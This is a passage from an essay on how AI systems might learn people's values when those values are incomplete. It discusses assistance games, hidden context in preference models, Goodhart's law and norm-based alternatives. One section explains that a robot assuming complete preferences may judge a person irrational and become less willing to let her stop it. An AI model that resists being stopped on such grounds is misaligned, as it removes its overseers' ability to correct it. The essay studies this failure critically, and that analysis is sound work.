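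Either way, an adviser that simply adopted v would be making his commitment for him. Wang doubts that AI systems could resolve hard choices as people do, because doing so would require them to change their own objectives, and it isn't obvious that we should want them to. For small choices, such as Lisbon or Barcelona for a holiday, tossing a coin is fine.

A group led by Dimitris Bertsimas showed how a machine can help people make a hard choice. According to Wang, they simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers across the United States. Sharing organs more widely makes access fairer but means longer journeys. The group identified the policies that were worse than some alternative by every measure and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

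A learner also has to remember which options it has given up. Suppose it gives up the original posting (8 and 3) for staying at home (4 and 7), which is permissible because neither is better. Later it gives up staying at home for a worse posting (7 and 2.5), which is also permissible on its own. The student now has something worse than his original posting on both functions. The learner can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse on every function than one it has already given up.

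### What an assistance game assumes

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a different model in 2016, now known as an assistance game. A person and a robot share one utility function, but only the person knows it. The robot tries to maximise this function but starts out uncertain about it, so it has to learn from the person's behaviour.

The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept supervision. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the student and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks him first, he will approve the action only if it is good for him, so the expected value is 6. This is an improvement on a robot that pursues a fixed goal whatever anyone tells it.

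The reasoning depends on the person having an answer. Suppose the robot gives u and v a 50% chance each of being the student's true utility function, and treats their numbers as on the same scale. If it acts now, either option has an expected score of 5.5. If it could find out which function was true, it would choose joining in one case, for a score of 8, and staying in the other, for a score of 7, which averages 7.5. It will accept a loss of up to 2 units to find out, perhaps by questioning him for weeks. But if both functions fit him equally well, there is nothing to find out.

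His answers could also mislead the robot. Suppose he has to choose each time and effectively tosses a coin, while the robot uses the Bradley-Terry model to interpret his choices. Joining and staying are 4 points apart on each function, in opposite directions, so each answer multiplies the odds in favour of one function by e⁴, or about 55. After any odd number of answers, one option is ahead by at least one, so the robot will assign at least 98% probability to one function. After 100 answers, one option will typically be ahead by about eight, and the robot will be practically certain even though his choices were effectively random.

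A more flexible robot would also consider that the options might be equal, and would probably conclude that they are. It would be more stable, but it would still fail the small-improvement test.

A person who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently on different occasions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a robot that assumes her preferences are complete will then conclude that she isn't fully rational. In the original model, a robot has less reason to defer to someone it considers irrational, especially if it is confident that it knows what she wants. Her lack of a preference could therefore make the robot less likely to let her stop it.

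Benavoli and colleagues conclude that such robots need to represent incomplete preferences. A simple first step is to let people say they can't compare two options, as Christiano and colleagues did, and then keep those answers in the data.

An adviser can also make the opposite mistake of treating ignorance as indeterminacy. If the student is torn only because he doesn't know how ill his mother is, he needs a doctor's opinion. Some philosophers think all hard choices are like this, with a best option that people can't identify. Wang rejects that view but doesn't argue against it. The small-improvement test can't settle the dispute, because someone who doesn't know which option is better may also stay undecided when one option is slightly improved. Still, an adviser can look for information that would matter under both functions, and stop asking when further answers only move its estimate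 back and forth.

### One score for many contexts

A learner can also create false certainty by combining answers that people gave for different reasons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) calls this the problem of hidden context. It arises when the model's inputs leave out something that affects people's judgements, such as who is answering, what instructions they had or what mood they were in.

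Suppose the nurse is rested on six days out of ten, and on those days she ranks management first, bedside nursing second and an insurance office third. On the other four days, after a bad meeting, she ranks bedside nursing first, the insurance office second and management third. A researcher who doesn't know about the meetings sees only these totals:

| Comparison | First job wins | Second job wins |
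|---|---|---|
| Management or bedside nursing | 60% | 40% |
| Management or insurance | 60% | 40% |
| Bedside nursing or insurance | 100% | 0% |

She chooses management over each of the other jobs 60% of the time. But if the researcher asks about all three pairs equally often and fits one Bradley-Terry score to each job, bedside nursing gets the highest score. The model predicts that she will choose it over management about 58% of the time, but she does so only 40% of the time. If the researcher drops the insurance office from the survey, management gets the highest score, even though she never ranks the insurance office first.

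Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with hidden context, this kind of fitting ranks options by their Borda count, a voting score that depends on how often an option beats the alternatives on average. Here, management wins 60% and 60% of its comparisons, and bedside nursing wins 40% and 100%, so bedside nursing ranks higher, with an average of 70% to management's 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the method shares a known fault of the Borda count, which is that it can reject an option that would beat every other option in a direct vote. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to give every answer its own score.

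The Borda count may be a sensible compromise, since the nurse always ranks bedside nursing first or second. But a researcher who thinks the model is estimating the nurse's utilities won't realise that it has applied a voting rule, or that the nurse might have preferred a different one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each option. A wide range could indicate hidden context, and the system could avoid options that score very badly in some contexts. But *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone don't determine both the average score and the spread, which reflects disagreement. For example, a gap of 1 between two options with a spread of 1 produces the same split of votes as a gap of 2 with a spread of 2. The paper proves that adding two reference points, called anchors, is enough to determine both the average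 and the spread.

Researchers also sometimes can't tell from pairwise comparisons which groups of people gave the answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that they need rankings of at least three options to do so. Suppose half of a population ranks three replies a-b-c, from best to worst, and the other half ranks them c-b-a. Every pair splits 50-50. The same happens in a second population where half the people rank them b-a-c and the other half rank them c-a-b. The natural compromise is everyone's middle choice, which is b in the first population and a in the second, but someone who saw only the pooled comparisons couldn't tell the two populations apart.

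Other recent methods give up the single score in different ways. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to infer a new person's reward function from a few of her choices. This avoids averaging one person's values into another's. But it assumes that each type of person has one "intrinsic reward function", so it would still treat the nurse's two rankings as noise. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) learns several rewards at once, such as informativeness and harmlessness, and keeps the trade-offs between them visible.

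The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common adjustment in which models give each annotator a number for how closely her choices follow a shared ranking. This can hide disagreement, because someone who answers carefully from a different point of view may get a low number, as if she weren't paying attention. A low number may also reflect real inattention, as the unstable ratings studied by Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. Even a learner that records disagreement may discard it at the end. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can "collapse acceptable alternatives into one selected target".

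### Goodhart's law without a single target

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, some trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of litter they brought from the pool, and the dolphins learned to tear the litter into smaller pieces. AI researchers often describe the danger of a badly specified objective in the same way. They imagine a person's true utility function and a proxy that resembles it, and argue that a powerful optimiser will find situations that score well on the proxy but not on the true function.

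Charlie Steiner argues in *Goodhart* that this picture wrongly assumes people have a single true utility function. A person is a physical system, and inferring her values requires choosing how to model that system, including what counts as part of the person and what to do when her statements conflict. Different reasonable choices give different values. The dolphin story makes sense because almost any sensible model implies that the trainers wanted a clean pool. In harder cases, there may be no single true function to measure the proxy's failure against.

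Steiner proposes that a learner should infer a person's values in several reasonable ways and compare the resulting models. The learner can then fail even if there is no single correct answer. It might act against a preference that appears in nearly all the models, model the person in a way she would object to, or settle a conflict between the models in a way she wouldn't accept. It might also change the world so much that the models no longer agree about anything. Steiner thinks a learner should avoid such situations, and he doesn't expect it to miss an exceptionally good outcome by doing so.

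An AI system can be clearly misaligned with a person even if her values are only partly determinate. The student's preferences leave open whether he should join or stay, but they rule out sitting out the war. A system that sent him abroad alone to sit it out would act against his values on every acceptable interpretation, while one that helped him stay would be neither clearly aligned nor clearly misaligned. A critic replied that if there were no fact about what a person wants overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI system was aligned with her, and so no alignment problem, but that would follow only if there were no facts about her wants at all.

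Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows that Goodhart's law can survive this change. In his example, the state of the world has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources require

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Suppose the world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, and an optimiser then maximises only happiness because nobody can measure beauty. The world ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If true utility is the sum of the two, it has fallen from 6 to about 4.25.

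But we can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing the exact trade-off. If happiness matters twice as much as beauty, utility still falls, from 9 to 8.5, and it falls whenever happiness matters less than about 2.4 times as much as beauty. If a person's values leave this ratio undetermined between 1 and 2, the result is worse under all her admissible utility functions. If the range extends to 3, the result is worse under some of them and better under others, because at a ratio of 3 utility rises from 12 to 12.75.

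Neth proves more generally that maximising a proxy will eventually make things worse if a condition he calls Actual Balance holds. The condition is that something the proxy ignores is above its minimum today, and that every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. This requires only an ordering of states from better to worse, which can be incomplete. But the condition doesn't always hold. In the same example, a world that starts with 2 units of each feature has a utility of 4 under x + y, so even the optimiser's lopsided result is an improvement.

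A reader of Steiner's work also defended the usual picture by arguing that researchers can assume a true utility function without believing that one exists, and show that proxies fail even then. If there is no such function, the reader added, learning values is presumably no easier. This is a good defence of the arguments that proxies fail. Steiner's criticism applies better to proposed solutions, because a designer who assumes a true function may build a machine to search for it.

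He accepts that his own proposal is circular. A learner has to know how people want to be modelled before it can choose its models, but it needs some model of them to find out. Another reader objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, since the future differs from the past and people want machines to invent new things. A learner can't always choose an option its models agree on, so it still needs a rule for when they disagree.

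### Building a utility function anyway

Armstrong agrees that people's values are underdefined, but thinks a machine could build a good enough utility function out of them. His 2019 research agenda, *Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function*, starts from partial preferences, which are the judgements people make when they imagine two situations that differ in a few respects. The student might think it would be better if his mother weren't alone, or if France were free. The machine would identify many such judgements, put them on a common scale, then weight and combine them.

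Higher-order preferences would help shape the process. The student wanted revenge on the Germans for killing his brother. If he didn't want that desire to influence him, the machine could give it less weight. Armstrong wants the result to be acceptable and to avoid disasters, but he doesn't claim it would be the one correct utility function.

The best objection is that the choice of scales and weights can decide the answer, as doubling v did. Higher-order preferences can settle some of the weights, but the student may be as torn about how to weigh his concerns as he is about what to do. Different versions of the procedure might then give different answers about whether he should go to war or stay at home. Armstrong could reply that either answer would be acceptable, which seems fair for this one choice. But a powerful machine would apply the same weights to everything, including choices the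 student had never considered and might have left open.

It is also unclear why the result has to be a single utility function. On Steiner's reading, Armstrong thinks a system maximising a utility function would have no reason to change itself, whereas other systems might. But that stability is useful only if the function is good. Neth similarly points out that a machine could satisfy all the axioms of utility theory and still kill everyone.

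### Norms for a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up preferences as the target. Their *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises what they call the preferentist approach. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the approach as assuming that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality consists of maximising preference satisfaction, and that aligning AI systems with preference data is a sound way to make them safe.

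Smart and colleagues also read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define values and relied on preferences instead. They collected the papers by following citations from four influential works, all on training systems with human preferences or feedback, so the sample may overstate how common this is in the field.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. A careers adviser, for example, should give accurate information, keep confidences, point out options the client has missed and not push her towards a job for the adviser's benefit. An AI adviser could do all this for the nurse without knowing her utility function, or whether she has one. Under these norms, when her preferences don't settle a choice, it would help her think and leave the decision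 to her.

This fits how people already deal with professionals. Patients don't expect a doctor to maximise their utility, and would be alarmed if one tried. But many of the norms for helping roles refer to the client's good. An adviser who must act in the nurse's interests has to form some view of what those interests are, and a carer for someone who can no longer decide may have to choose for them. In those cases, the role limits how the helper may act, but the helper still has to work out what the person values.

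The people affected by a system may not agree on its norms either, and an existing role may be unjust. Anyone writing a rule for reaching fair agreement would have to choose whose objections count and how much, and combining preferences requires the same kinds of choices.

### Denying that there is a target

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, rejects the idea that human values define "a unique, static alignment target". He separates three difficulties: people disagree about what the target should be, it is hard to find out what they want, and what they want changes. AI systems may cause some of these changes, as in the cases Carroll and colleagues studied.

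Großmann considers a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to align AI systems with principles that emerge from a fair process rather than look for one correct set of values. He finds this more plausible than assuming a single value system, but argues that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. He also accepts that people can build useful systems while managing conflicts between objectives, as long as they recognise that they are still making value judgements.

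The best objection to his argument is that it combines several reasons for doubting that a target exists, and they don't all support the same conclusion. If the nurse and the student want different things, each of them could still have an exact utility function. If the nurse's values change at 33, she could have had one exact function before and another afterwards. If nobody can find out what she wants, the evidence underdetermines her utility function, but she could still have an exact one. To show that one person's values at one time are indeterminate, we need cases like the student's, where more than one utility function fits everything about him.

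Even in those cases, alignment can have a definite meaning for many decisions. Großmann allows this for narrow tasks, where designers can specify a target such as a list of approved actions. He also insists that they fix the target in advance, because otherwise people can call almost any harmful outcome unintended afterwards and count it as misalignment. A partial ranking can meet this requirement. The student could write down before the war that nobody should send him abroad alone. A machine that sent him abroad alone would then have failed him, even if he never chose between the army and his mother.
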